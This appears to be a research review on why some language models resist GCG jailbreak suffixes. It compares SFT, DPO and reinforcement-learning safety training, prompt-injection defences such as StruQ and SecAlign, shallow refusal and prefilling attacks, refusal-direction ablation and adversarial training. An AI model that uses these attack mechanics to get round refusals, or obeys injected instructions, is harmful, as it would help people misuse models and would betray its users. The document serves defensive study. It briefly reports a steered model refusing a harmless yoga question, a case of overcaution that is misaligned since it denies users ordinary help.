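Meade and colleagues made the best-known comparison of the two kinds of training. They used 13 models, six of which were preference-trained: two sizes each of Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, and two versions of Starling 7B. The other seven included Vicuna and Koala.

For each model or group of models under attack, the team searched for three strings, each meant to work on the same 25 harmful requests. A search could run for up to 24 hours and took about 1,730 steps on average, more than three times the usual 500. The Llama Guard classifier judged the replies, and the team reported the change in attack success rate, counting any decrease as zero.

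Even strings tuned on a preference-trained model often failed against that model. The three strings tuned on Llama 2 13B Chat raised its attack success rate by only 4 points on average, and two of them produced no harmful replies. This roughly matches HarmBench, where a single string meant for many requests also rarely worked on this model.

The team also trained several models of its own to study imitation more closely. The table shows how far GCG raised the ASR after 100 steps, averaged over three searches.

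| Model | How it learned to refuse | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT, then RLHF | 0 points |
| Starling 7B (beta version) | Preference optimization | 0 points |
| Vicuna 7B | Imitating ChatGPT's answers | 40 or more |
| Llama 2 7B base, fine-tuned | Imitating Llama 2 7B Chat's answers | 40 or more |
| Llama 2 7B base, fine-tuned | 2,000 safety examples among general instructions | 40 or more |
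| Llama 2 7B base, fine-tuned | Synthetic answers that followed a few written guidelines | 40 or more |

The fourth row is the most informative. Meade and colleagues took user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer them, and fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on the answers. The fine-tuned model learned to refuse harmful requests when no attack was added, but it did not acquire Llama 2 7B Chat's resistance to GCG.

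Differences in system prompts may account for some of Vicuna's weakness. Llama 2 Chat and Starling ran with instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Vicuna's instructions were only to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. This difference is unlikely to explain the result for the model that imitated Llama 2 Chat, because the team trained it with the same safety prompt.

The difference in training prompts is a more serious problem. Meta trained on adversarial prompts, while people who shared their ChatGPT conversations were mostly asking for ordinary help. The imitating model was therefore trained mainly on Llama 2 Chat's responses to ordinary requests. Llama 2 7B Chat also learned partly by imitating the 70B model, before a final round of reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show whether that final round supplied most of the 7B model's resistance or whether imitation works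 much better when the prompts are adversarial and a reward model selects the answers.

### The pairs that could isolate the method

The study includes one pair of models that differ only in training method. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of Sheared LLaMA, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from a larger one, on Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. They used SFT for one copy and DPO for the other. GCG broke both equally fast, and the strings it found were about equally effective.

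The team suspects that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. This is plausible, because the smallest Qwen2.5 chat models were also very vulnerable to attack. But the team proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it would mean that preference optimization needs something else to produce resistance. Meade and colleagues themselves name data and scale as other factors that may matter.

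Starling and OpenChat 3.5 may be a second pair. They use the same chat template, which suggests that Starling's developers started from OpenChat, one of the seven models without preference training for safety, and added preference optimization. If so, Starling's resistance to transfer attacks may come partly from OpenChat, since strings tuned on other models usually failed on OpenChat too. The 100-step comparison included Starling but not OpenChat, so it can't show how much preference optimization helped against a direct search.

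### The stages of Tulu 3

The Allen Institute for AI released the 8B version of Tulu 3 after every training stage, so researchers can follow one model through its training. The stages are SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics problems, which the institute calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced.

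Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four versions with GCG, with prompts that another model repeatedly rewrote, and with ready-made jailbreak templates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests within ten steps.

| Stage | GCG | Rewritten prompts | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

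The base model had never learned to refuse, so its 100% rate is unsurprising. Among the other three, the model trained only by imitation resisted best, and DPO made it easier to break. GCG gave almost the same order on a second benchmark, with rates of 34%, 58% and 58%. Developers normally release the model from the last stage, which here was not the most resistant.

This looks like the opposite of what Meade and colleagues found. But GCG changes one token at a time, so after ten steps much of the string is still the filler it started with. At that point the ASR partly measures how readily a model answers a harmful request with some odd text attached. A search of several hundred steps could raise all three rates and might change their order.

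The published tables also leave out the rates without an attack. All three attacks succeeded more often after DPO, but this could be because the model had simply become more willing to help, in which case its remaining refusals might be as firm as before. Each attack was repeated with ten random seeds, so the rates are fairly precise. However, each stage had only one trained model, and Chang and colleagues found that the order of post-training examples alone can shift a model's failure rate.

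Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to a fixed set of preferences with few adversarial examples, and that RLVR, which marks answers only as right or wrong, can make careful refusals a lower priority. The RLVR explanation fits the results for templates, whose success rate rose from 67% to 90% after RLVR. GCG's success rate went from 52% to 54%, which is within the margin of error, so there is almost no change to explain.

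A simpler explanation could also cover both stages. Tulu 3 learned refusals from examples in its SFT data, and these refusals may have faded if later stages mainly rewarded other things. Maini and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned safe models on school mathematics, which is close to what RLVR does. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether penalizing harmful answers works, because the later stages may have done little of it. Retraining the DPO stage with many more pairs of refusals and harmful answers would test this, which is possible because the data and code are public.

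### Reinforcement learning aimed at safety

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is free of that particular problem, because safety was the purpose of its extra training. Alibaba took the ordinary Qwen3-4B and applied reinforcement learning with adversarial prompts in natural language. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the effect depended on the attack:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
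| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| Rewritten prompts | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

On the second benchmark, GCG's success rate rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GCG strings and the natural-language prompts used in training. That would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why the attack's success rate more than doubled. Llama 2 Chat was also trained on natural-language prompts, and it resists GCG well.

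The judge may be part of the reason. It counted a reply as safe only if the model refused without giving any harmful details, or answered a clearly harmless version of the request. If reinforcement learning taught the model to discuss a sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing outright, the judge would flag more of its replies. The same change might also have made the model easier to break, because a model that often starts to engage with a harmful request needs less of a push to continue. Checking the replies by hand, with and without the attack, would help separate these explanations.

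The protection also varied by topic. Against template attacks, the safety training greatly increased the computation needed to attack requests about harassment and bullying. For requests about cybercrime and other illegal activities, however, attackers achieved more per unit of computation than they did against the ordinary model. The training method was the same for every topic. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the protection varied because the safety data covered some topics much better than others.

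### Different methods with the same prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues held more fixed than any of these comparisons. They began with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and gave it a light round of SFT on reasoning traces, in which DeepSeek-R1 thinks through a harmful request before answering. From that point they trained separate models with the same prompts and about the same computation:

- SFT on more of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers.
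- DPO on pairs that a reward model had ranked, with an SFT term added to the loss.
- Reinforcement learning in which the model reasons before it answers.

A further model had reinforcement learning without any reasoning, in both the light SFT round and the main stage.

Averaged over four attacks, reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between stopping attacks and answering harmless questions. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning. Increasing the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the reinforcement-learning models safer but more prone to refuse, while it made little difference to the SFT and DPO models. DPO therefore behaved more like SFT than like reinforcement learning here, perhaps because both learned from a fixed set of replies.

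The order changed under GCG alone, where SFT with reasoning held up better than reinforcement learning without it. Reinforcement learning with reasoning was still the best. For the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the published figures imply an ASR of about 10% for reinforcement learning with reasoning and 18% for SFT with reasoning.

Part of the advantage of reasoning comes from the scoring. When a model finished its reasoning properly, the judge scored only its final answer. GCG sometimes made a model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then a safe final answer. The judge counted this as a successful defense, even though anyone running the model could read the harmful text. This rule probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did better than SFT, because the SFT model finished its reasoning more often under attack (92% of the time,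 against 69%) and so benefited from the rule more often. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search could do better against their model, though they expect it would also do better against the others.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that adding reinforcement learning made models more resistant to GCG than supervised fine-tuning alone, although neither stage included GCG strings. The models learn to back up and correct themselves partway through an unsafe reply. Reinforcement learning took 550 GPU-hours on top of the 250 for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from more training rather than a different kind of training.

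### Evidence from prompt injection

The strongest evidence that a penalty helps comes from a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page. The user's own request is harmless, so the model should carry it out and ignore the hidden instruction. The attacker has no refusal to overcome, but can still use GCG to find a string that makes the model more likely to follow the hidden instruction.

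*StruQ* (2024) describes a defense that uses only SFT. The method inserts extra instructions into the data part of ordinary training examples and trains the model to answer the real instruction. Hand-written injections then succeeded at most 2% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 58% on a model built from LLaMA 7B and from 99% to 56% on one built from Mistral 7B.

SecAlign uses similar examples but adds the answer to the injected instruction as the bad reply, and trains with DPO. Chen and colleagues ran GCG against five models with each defense:

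| Model | No defense | StruQ (SFT) | SecAlign (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84% | 4% | 0% |

Neither StruQ nor SecAlign was trained on GCG strings. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, GCG can show little difference between the two defenses, but another automated attack succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign. SecAlign also did better with a fifth of the training examples than StruQ did with all of them, so the amount of data can't explain its lead. Five repeated runs gave nearly identical results, so chance is also an unlikely explanation.

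The two defenses differ in more than the penalty. For the three base models, SecAlign applies ordinary SFT and then DPO, while StruQ has a single stage. StruQ also leaves half of its examples without an injection, whereas every example in SecAlign's DPO stage contains one. Comparing preference methods with each other avoids these differences. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the same preference data with ORPO, DPO and KTO. GCG's success rate was 34% with ORPO, which adds only a slight penalty for the bad reply to the SFT loss, and 15% with DPO. It was 9% with KTO, which is designed to make replies more useful instead of maximizing the difference between two replies, but KTO took five times as much computing time as DPO. The method with the mildest penalty gave the weakest protection, as expected if penalizing bad replies helps, but three methods are too few to establish a trend.

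Low attack success rates under GCG don't mean that a fine-tuned model is secure. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuning defenses such as StruQ and SecAlign with attacks designed for them. In the "purple" experiment by Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, DPO also slowed GCG without stopping it.

### The same method with different data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to SecAlign, kept DPO but changed the training data for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. SecAlign had always put injections at the end of the data in each training example, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own. It completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of models that use software tools, compared with 59.8% before the defense. Putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised the figure to 84.5%.

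The team then varied who wrote the good and bad replies, with the prompts and the training method unchanged. This comparison doesn't report GCG separately, but the effect on other injections was large:

| Source of the replies | ASR on SEP | ASR on InjecAgent | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.0% | 0.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 36.2% | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 3.4% | 2.4% | 15.5% |

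SEP and InjecAgent are public collections of prompt injections. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result with GPT-5's answers to their unfamiliar style, which meant that training taught the model to answer like another model instead of making it more secure. This can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003's replies also came from another model and gave about as much protection as the trained model's own, though they made it much less useful. Changing only the replies shifted the ASR by more than 30 points, comparable to the gap between SFT and DPO in some of the earlier tests.

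### Whether the method or the data explains the gap

The training method seems to matter when the training data penalizes the behavior that the attacker wants. SecAlign is the clearest case, and the reinforcement-learning results of Kim, Tajwar and colleagues suggest the same for refusals. But preference optimization gives no general resistance to GCG. Before SecAlign was applied, GCG injections succeeded 84% of the time on Llama 3 8B Instruct, even though the model had already been through DPO with safety examples. Those examples had taught it to refuse harmful requests, which doesn't protect against injected instructions to do something harmless that the user didn't ask for.

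Llama 2 Chat therefore most likely resists these attacks better than Vicuna because Meta used both a large set of adversarial prompts and a training stage that lowered the probability of harmful answers to them. Vicuna had neither. Studies that vary only the number of refusals in SFT can't show what effect those prompts would have had with a different training method. The missing experiment would train one base model on ordinary or adversarial harmful prompts, using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning for each set. Training each version several times and attacking it with GCG for at least 500 steps would show whether the training method helps with both sets of prompts or only with the adversarial ones. The experiment would have to exclude methods such as CAPO, which adds attacks to preference optimization and so changes two things at once.

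Human red-teaming is the hardest part of Meta's effort to evaluate, because it produced many of the prompts used in the other stages. Meade and colleagues note that several of their preference-trained models had undergone extensive human red-teaming. Starling is a partial counterexample, because its developers relied on feedback from AI models and GCG still made no progress against it in the first 100 steps. Extensive human red-teaming may therefore be unnecessary for resisting a search of that length, but one model whose origins are uncertain is weak evidence.

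## How deep the refusal goes

Chen and colleagues found that DPO made unwanted replies far less probable, but their figures cover whole replies and don't show which words became less probable. That matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(remaining tokens | request, first token)

If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first few tokens close to zero, the whole answer becomes very improbable, even if the probability of the rest given those tokens hasn't changed. A model trained this way has shallow refusal, which depends almost entirely on the first few tokens of the reply. A model with deep refusal could begin a harmful answer and still stop.

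Shallow refusal makes a model easier to attack with GCG, which searches only for a string that makes an agreeing opening probable. If safety training affects only the opening of a response, a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply, because it tends to continue text coherently.

### Measuring depth

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured depth by comparing chat models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, prepared a harmful answer to each, and had both models predict every token of the answer from the tokens before it. At each position they computed

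difference = Σ p_chat(v) × log(p_chat(v) ÷ p_base(v))

where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models make the same prediction. For Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Well into a harmful answer, the chat models predicted nearly the same words as models that had never learned to refuse.

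The opening of a reply also strongly affects base models. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models what usually follows an apology, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by teaching a stock opening. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

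The opposite test, called prefilling, starts the reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% after 40.

Qi and colleagues think that the two common training methods, SFT and RLHF, both encourage refusals that depend on the first few words of the reply. People who write example refusals for SFT refuse from the first word, since it is unnatural to start helping with a crime and then decline. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

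The details of preference training can still change how deep the refusal goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, and it made the models more resistant to prefilling.

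### Teaching a model to recover

If shallow refusal makes models easier to attack, deepening it should make them more resistant. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model had to produce the refusal after reading the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers:

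loss = 0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log p(earlier answer | harmless request)

The KL divergence rose at later positions, and the model's win rate on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table shows the attack success rates on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 requests, and AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

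| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The main comparison is with the original model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra refusals rather than their unusual form. The extra refusals probably explain a small part of the improvement, since Meta had already trained that model on roughly 100,000 safety examples.

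Recovery training stopped nearly all prefilling attacks but left GCG with a substantial success rate. If GCG worked only by getting the model to open with agreement, it should rarely do better than prefilling, which supplies a harmful opening directly. That was true on HEx-PHI before the training, but afterwards GCG succeeded on 18.4% of requests and prefilling on at most 4.5%. GCG's strings must therefore do more than change the first words of the response, and recovery training that includes no such strings doesn't fully counteract this. GCG was also not adapted to the new training, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks may do better.

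They also approached the question from the other side, by protecting the opening during later fine-tuning. For each token y_t of a training example, their constrained objective adds the loss

−(2 ÷ β_t) × log σ(β_t × log(p(y_t) ÷ p₀(y_t)))

where p₀ is the probability before fine-tuning. A large β_t weakens the training signal as soon as a token becomes more probable than it used to be. When a token is ten times as probable as before, the signal has 2% of its ordinary strength if β_t is 2, and 89% if β_t is 0.1. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

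Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% without the constraint, but only to 4.6% with it. Fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarizing dialogues, raised the rate to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the model improved at the task by nearly the same amount either way. These results support the view that refusal depends heavily on the first five tokens, but they concern attacks that retrain the model and don't measure resistance to GCG.

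### Where refusal sits in the network

Depth along the reply describes when a model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what inside the model leads it to do so. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted the average activations:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

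They calculated this at every layer, for each of the template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply, and kept the vector with the clearest effect on refusal, called the refusal direction. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

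The 13 models include both Llama 2 Chat and Qwen, which GCG breaks at very different rates, so the existence of such a direction can't alone explain why some models resist. A more promising explanation is that models differ in how easily a string can suppress it. Arditi and colleagues examined one GCG string on Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal direction stayed strong when they added a random string, but the GCG string reduced it to about the level seen for harmless requests, because the parts of the network that normally write the direction attended to the string instead of the request.

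That was one string on one model, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later studied 1,200 GCG strings on Gemma 2 2B and found a similar pattern. The strings acted mainly through the template tokens just before the reply. When the team blocked attention from the string to those tokens, nearly all attacks failed. They usually failed even when the reply already began with an agreeing phrase, which is further evidence that the strings do more than get the model to start by agreeing. Strings that worked on many different requests tended to dominate those tokens more strongly (a correlation of 0.55).

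Damping the strongest attention links into the template tokens reduced GCG's success from about 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about two points at most. The tests used attack strings made before the damping was applied, so these figures don't show how well the defense would work against a new search.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked which strings work on requests they weren't made for. They generated 10,000 GCG strings for each of four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 13B, and measured how far each string pushed the activations away from the refusal direction:

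push = r · (activation for the request) − r · (activation for the request with the string)

On all four models, attacks succeeded more often when the push was larger. With the other measures held at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 7B Chat and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation. On three of the models, requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. This pattern was clearest on Vicuna, but Vicuna complies with some requests even without an attack string, which could explain part of the result.

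Attack strings made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two. Perhaps a string has to produce a larger push to break a resistant model, and that push is more than enough to break a weaker one, but too few strings transferred from Qwen to Llama to test this.

The single refusal direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that different jailbreaks suppress different internal concepts. They also cite earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal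 separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Training that strengthens one direction might therefore leave the model vulnerable to attacks that work in other ways. One form of adversarial training suppresses the refusal direction to teach the model to refuse without it.

### The same weights in a different context

A model's resistance depends on the text before a request as well as on its weights. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B Chat, it complied with 22.6% of HarmBench requests under Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and with 79.9% when they left the prompt out. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% with a system prompt and 74.8% without one. Further tests suggested that the prompts' wording did not fully explain the difference between the models, and that Llama 2 may respond more to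 system prompts.

HarmBench uses each model's default prompt, so part of Llama 2 Chat's advantage there may come from the prompt. The prompt can't explain the whole advantage, because GCG quickly broke a model that Meade and colleagues trained with the same prompt to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat.

Even system prompts that have nothing to do with safety can change whether an attack succeeds. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks against seven models in their default state. They reused those attacks after adding one of five system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the models complied with plain harmful requests in any state, but in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate.

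One of the three attacks, LAA, optimizes a string as GCG does, but it uses the model's output probabilities instead of gradients. GCG was not among the three. The table shows LAA's success on 50 requests.

| Model | Default state | Range over five personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2% | 10% to 58% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 14% | 6% to 38% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% | 72% to 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 98% | 92% to 100% |
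| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% to 98% |

A single test of Llama 2 7B Chat can therefore be badly misleading. The gap between models is more stable, since Llama 2 7B Chat in its worst state still resisted better than Vicuna in its best. Searching for new strings in each state might raise the attack success rates further, because these strings were made only for the default state.

Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed, using Llama 2 13B Chat's activations just before it replied. Each state's average position along the classifier's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate, though there were only six states. For everyday role prompts that the classifier had not seen, such as "Math Teacher", the correlation was 0.61. Park and colleagues call the relationship predictive, not causal. Something the classifier doesn't measure might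 link both the personality prompt and the activations to attack success.

### Stopping partway through a reply

A model that has begun a harmful answer may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones even deep into the text. This signal is clearest when the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn are reinserted partway through. Models with shallow refusals seem not to have learned to act on it.

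In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to abandon an unsafe reply after starting it. They gave the model a special reset token. When the model produces it, the surrounding software deletes everything written so far, and the user sees only what comes next. In SFT, the model learned to follow the start of an unsafe reply with the token and a safe reply. In DPO, it learned to prefer a reply that starts badly and resets over one that stays unsafe, and a safe reply over one that resets for no reason.

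The comparison models used the same base models, training data and two training methods, but without resets. The experiment therefore tests depth better than one that compares a retrained model with its original.

| Attack | Gemma 2 2B | With backtracking | Llama 3 8B | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| GCG adapted to backtracking | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
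| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

As in the recovery experiment, prefilling lost more of its effectiveness than GCG did. The adapted attack used about four times the usual computation and did no better than ordinary GCG on Gemma. But AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks and wasn't designed for this defense, beat it easily, so the adapted attack was not the strongest possible. Zhang and colleagues say the models are still far from adequately robust.

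Backtracking hardly worked with SFT alone. After SFT, the Llama model reset on 0.2% of harmful test requests, compared with 49.9% after DPO. As in the prompt-injection experiments, training on good behavior alone was less effective than also giving the model bad behavior to reject.

The method relies on a company running the model and deleting the rejected text. Someone running the weights at home can read the text before the reset. Circuit breakers also act on later parts of a reply but don't depend on deletion.

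### Reasoning before the reply

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced, trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers remove the rules from the prompts, filter the results with a reward model, and fine-tune a second model on the remaining examples so it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning often follows.

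Training a model to reason before it answers could deepen refusal, since an attacker has to get past the reasoning as well as the opening of the reply. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on reasoning from larger ones and found that unsafe habits survived the training. The trained models' predictions had moved least from the original models' on the unsafe replies, by the same kind of KL measure used to show that refusal is shallow. Many requests that drew an unsafe reply also got safe replies in more than half of eight attempts. Choosing the attempt whose activations were least like the original model's lowered the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average. The test prompts were in ordinary language, so these results don't measure resistance to token-level search.

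The most direct evidence on GCG is still the experiment by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning with reasoning did best. Other studies have tested whether a finished model resists better when it reasons for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them on the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading message inserted, more reasoning usually made attacks less successful, including attacks closely related to GCG that altered embeddings directly. Results on harmful requests were mixed, partly because attackers found phrasings that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules.

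In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust with more reasoning, but only while that reasoning stays hidden from the attacker. If the attacker has access to it, as is normal for a model with public weights, more reasoning makes the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, which would make it a poor substitute for good training.

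One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning on resistance to GCG, although it tests prompt injection with strings transferred from another model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings made on Qwen3-4B against two versions of the much larger Qwen3-235B. Strings made for a single task succeeded 24.4% of the time on the ordinary version and 21.7% on the version that reasons at length. For strings made for many tasks, the rates were 29.6% and 22.3%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, so these differences are weak evidence that reasoning helps.

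### Whether depth separates released models

Retraining one model for deeper refusal clearly makes GCG less successful, but released models can resist GCG without deep refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat, the best-studied of the resistant models, has shallow refusals by the KL measure and often fails under prefilling, yet it resists GCG far better than Vicuna 7B. Gemma 7B also has shallow refusals, and it was among the harder models to break in the tests by Xiu and colleagues.

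A shallow refusal, one that depends only on the first few tokens, can still be hard to break. If training has made an agreeing opening extremely improbable, the search may need many steps to produce one, even though the model would then comply. Llama 2 Chat's penalty on harmful answers could have had this effect. On this account, differences in how improbable that opening is explain much of the gap in resistance between released models, while a deeper refusal limits the harmful output after a model has started to agree. This is speculative, because nobody seems to have measured both properties across the models that GCG tests usually compare.

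Researchers could start with Llama 2 7B Chat, Orca 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, because they share a base model. For each one, they could measure how unlikely it is to open by agreeing, how often it recovers after 5, 20 or 100 harmful tokens, and how many steps GCG needs. If Vicuna recovers about as often as Llama 2 Chat, depth can't explain the difference in their resistance to GCG.

A training experiment could then separate the two causes. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the Llama 2 base model on the same harmful requests, training some copies on ordinary refusals, some on refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer, and some with a DPO penalty on the opening words alone. They would need several training runs of each version. They would also need to test each one against attacks optimized for the whole reply as well as for the opening, because a defense based on recovery could resist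 only the attacks that target the first sentence.

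## Training on attacks

Adversarial training has the model practise refusing under attack, whereas recovery training made GCG less successful without using any GCG strings. Adversarial training can't explain why Llama 2 Chat resists GCG better than Vicuna, because neither model was trained on such attacks. But its effect is easy to test, since researchers can remove the attacks and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

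### The objective

Adversarial training puts one optimization problem inside another:

minimize over θ: average over requests x of [maximum over δ in T(x) of loss(θ, x + δ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change to the request, and T(x) for the set of changes that the training allows. The inner problem is to find the change that makes the model do worst, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters so that the model does well despite that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a language model, so training uses the best attack that a short search finds.

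An attacker usually wants a particular harmful answer, so the inner search looks for the change that makes that answer most probable. For R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues then added up three losses:

toward loss = −log p(refusal | attacked request)

away loss = −log(1 − p(harmful answer | attacked request))

utility loss = −log p(good answer | harmless request)

The toward loss is ordinary SFT on refusals, except that the request includes an attack. The away loss penalizes the harmful answer, much as DPO penalizes a rejected reply. The utility loss discourages the model from refusing everything, which would otherwise let it do well on the other two losses.

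Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used log p(harmful answer | attacked request) as the away loss instead. The two versions differ most once the harmful answer is already improbable. At a probability of 0.001, the R2D2 version pushes that probability down about a thousandth as hard as the newer one, whose push doesn't weaken as the probability falls. Because of this, Xhonneux and colleagues had to cap the toward and away losses in CAT, one of their two methods, to keep models from refusing harmless requests. They also tried the R2D2 version but couldn't find a setting that made a model both robust and useful.

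### R2D2 step by step

At about 20 minutes per string, GCG is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with attack strings and improved the strings a little at a time:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool at random.
2. Run GCG on each for five steps against the current version of the model.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on the attacked requests, and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.
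4. Update the parameters to reduce the sum of the three.
5. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the strings from scratch to keep the pool varied.

Training the Mistral 7B base model for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding a new string for each of the 4,000 draws would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. But the training attacks are weak, because with these settings a string gets roughly 50 search steps on average before a restart, about a tenth of what an ordinary GCG attack uses.

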